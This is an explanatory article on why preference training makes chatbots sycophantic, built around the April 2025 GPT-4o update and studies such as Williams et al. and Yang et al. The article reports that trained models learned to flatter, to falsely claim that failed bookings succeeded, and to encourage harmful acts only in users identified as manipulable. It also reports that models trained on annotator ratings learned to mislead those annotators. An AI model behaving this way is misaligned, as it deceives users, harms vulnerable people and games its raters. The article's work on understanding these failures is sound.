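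Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The April update was live for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases. A newspaper's collection of cases also can't show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

### Why approval rewards agreement

A rating records how an answer feels when the user reads it. Suppose a café owner asks ChatGPT whether the sales forecast in her loan application is realistic. An accurate answer would say that her sales would have to double and the bank will probably refuse, while a flattering one would praise her ambition. She would rate the answer right away but learn which kind was better only when the bank replied weeks later.

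Suppose 60% of users in her position prefer the flattering answer when they see both. If the preferred answer earns 1 and the other earns 0, flattery earns 0.6 on average and accuracy 0.4. A model that currently flatters 30% of the time has an average reward of

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46

Flattery scores 0.14 above this average and accuracy scores 0.06 below it, so training makes flattery more likely. Flattery still scores higher than accuracy when the model flatters 60% of the time, so the shift continues past that point. Unless something counteracts it, the model ends up flattering almost everyone, including the 40% who wanted the truth.

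*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among high-reward answers. In the café example, flattery makes up 30% of the model's answers but 39% of the winning ones.

Another reward can oppose the ratings. Suppose ratings have a weight of w, and a separate accuracy score has the remaining weight, 1 − w. Flattery earns the higher total if

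0.2w > d(1 − w)

where d is the accurate answer's lead on the accuracy score. For a question with a checkable answer, d might be 1, and ratings would need more than 83% of the weight before flattery won. For advice about a business or a marriage, a grader model may hardly be able to tell which answer is better. If d is only 0.1, ratings win with just over a third of the weight. The numbers are invented, but they show how a model could keep doing well on maths and coding tests while its personal advice got worse.

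### Finding the users who can be manipulated

A model can get even higher ratings if it flatters only the users who like flattery and is frank with everyone else. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed five months before the April update that training can produce this behaviour.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already gone through safety training, and used other AI models to play the users. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users and then trained on the conversations they rated highest and lowest, much as in Cursor's loop. The conversations began from about 128,000 starting points in four settings: therapy-like chats, travel bookings, advice on risky choices and political questions.

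At first every simulated user was "gameable", meaning the model could win their approval through harmful behaviour. In the booking setting, the tool always failed, but users couldn't see this and tended to give bad ratings if the model admitted it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In the therapy setting, it learned to encourage people who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs.

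Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users gameable. The model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2%, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It could identify the gameable users from background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, though the result held without the hints of gullibility. A developer could easily miss this problem. A developer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a gameable user, and the average satisfaction reported in a trial would look excellent.

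The obvious remedies helped less than the researchers expected. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the training material, did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, though, the model stopped lying after this filtering but learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

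The experiment shows what training does if some users reward harmful answers, but not how common such users are, because the researchers set their share at 2% and wrote the simulated users' behaviour. They considered a trial with real people too costly and possibly unethical. The ChatGPT update later confirmed, with a huge number of real users, that ratings can favour agreement, but OpenAI's accounts contain no evidence that GPT-4o had learned to single out vulnerable people.

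### Sycophancy before any ratings

More recent work suggests that ratings are only part of the cause. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. One of their three tests measures how often a model's advice flatters or spares the user, for example by avoiding direct guidance or accepting a doubtful premise. The scores are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic:

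| Model | Before post-training | After imitating written answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Most of the increase in sycophancy came from imitation training, before preference training began. The first column is less reliable than the others because models at that stage needed a different prompt and gave some incoherent answers. Across all three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest late increase, about 12 points on a test of agreement with users' opinions, came in OLMo 3's final stage, which rewards answers that software can check.

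Yang and colleagues' results are good evidence that preferences don't cause all sycophancy, but they don't rule out user ratings as a cause in the April update. The study used fixed, public sets of preferences, whereas OpenAI used live ratings from people judging answers to their own questions. ChatGPT also became noticeably more sycophantic in a single update to an existing model. Both findings can be true if imitation makes a model agreeable and users' ratings then make it more so.

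The datasets that most strongly activated the models' internal patterns for sycophancy were all collections of written answers for models to imitate. A developer that replaces users' ratings with example answers from hired writers could therefore still train its model to flatter users.

### Paid raters and overruled testers

Paid raters also reward agreement, so OpenAI might not have avoided the problem by relying on professionals instead of users. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of preference data collected by Anthropic. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, and raters sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on annotators' ratings taught models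 to mislead the annotators about factual and coding questions.

Doctors and bankers judging work in their own field should be harder to fool about facts than the users who rated ChatGPT's answers. Williams and colleagues also point out that the model usually has no information about an outside rater, so it can't exploit that person's particular weaknesses. A banker who grades the answer about the café also isn't hoping to hear that the loan will be approved.

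The arithmetic in the café example still applies when the raters are bankers. Professionals often disagree about which piece of work is better. If 60% prefer a confident credit memo to one that discloses a gap in the borrower's accounts, training on their choices will gradually teach the model to stop mentioning such gaps. A rubric could prevent this by requiring the memo to mention the gap, but only if the rubric's author thought to include that requirement.

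OpenAI's own testers were experts in how ChatGPT should behave, and some of them noticed a problem that the automated tests and the user trial had missed. This is the best argument for expert review in the episode, but it would be weaker if the testers had often disliked updates that turned out to be harmless, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often they did. Their judgement did not protect users, because OpenAI treated it as one opinion to weigh against the trial results.

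Expert taste may have contributed to the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team that said the update felt off, had helped change ChatGPT over the years from cautious and robotic to warm and empathetic. According to *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth also makes models more sycophantic.

### Ratings since the withdrawal

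OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including personality, deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release. It committed to doing this based on testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. Under that policy, the testers' warning in April would have carried much more weight. OpenAI also added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an extra trial stage in which volunteer users give feedback.

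In its first account, OpenAI had also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether that helps depends on how it measures satisfaction. The trial users came back to the sycophantic version more often, so rewarding the model when users return would have favoured the same update. Asking the café owner a month later whether the advice had helped would measure satisfaction better, but it would take longer.

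For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on fixed test conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. Results from real conversations are more useful, because the model had been trained on such scores. In early trials, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. OpenAI still used signals from users, such as when they switched models and which responses they preferred, to continuously train the software that chose which GPT-5 model would answer a question.

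Many users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI soon made it friendlier. In its announcement, quoted in the forum post *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, OpenAI promised touches like "Good question" and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In October it released an update made with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI says the update reduced responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. That month the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

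Schechner and colleagues report that in December Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and that he thought the company had mitigated the worst effects of this approach. Tangermann notes in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* that Altman also wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, a public leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two answers. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in February 2026 despite a backlash from users attached to its personality, according to CIO&Leader's *ChatGPT just replaced GPT-5.3 with GPT-5.5*.

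OpenAI has described a less risky use of user feedback. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reports that the new default model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Users only point out possible mistakes, and a separate check determines whether the new answer is accurate, so pleasing users does not improve the model's result. OpenAI did not say whether thumbs-up ratings are still part of the reward. Flagged conversations also leave out mistakes that pleased users, such as telling the café owner that her forecast was sound.
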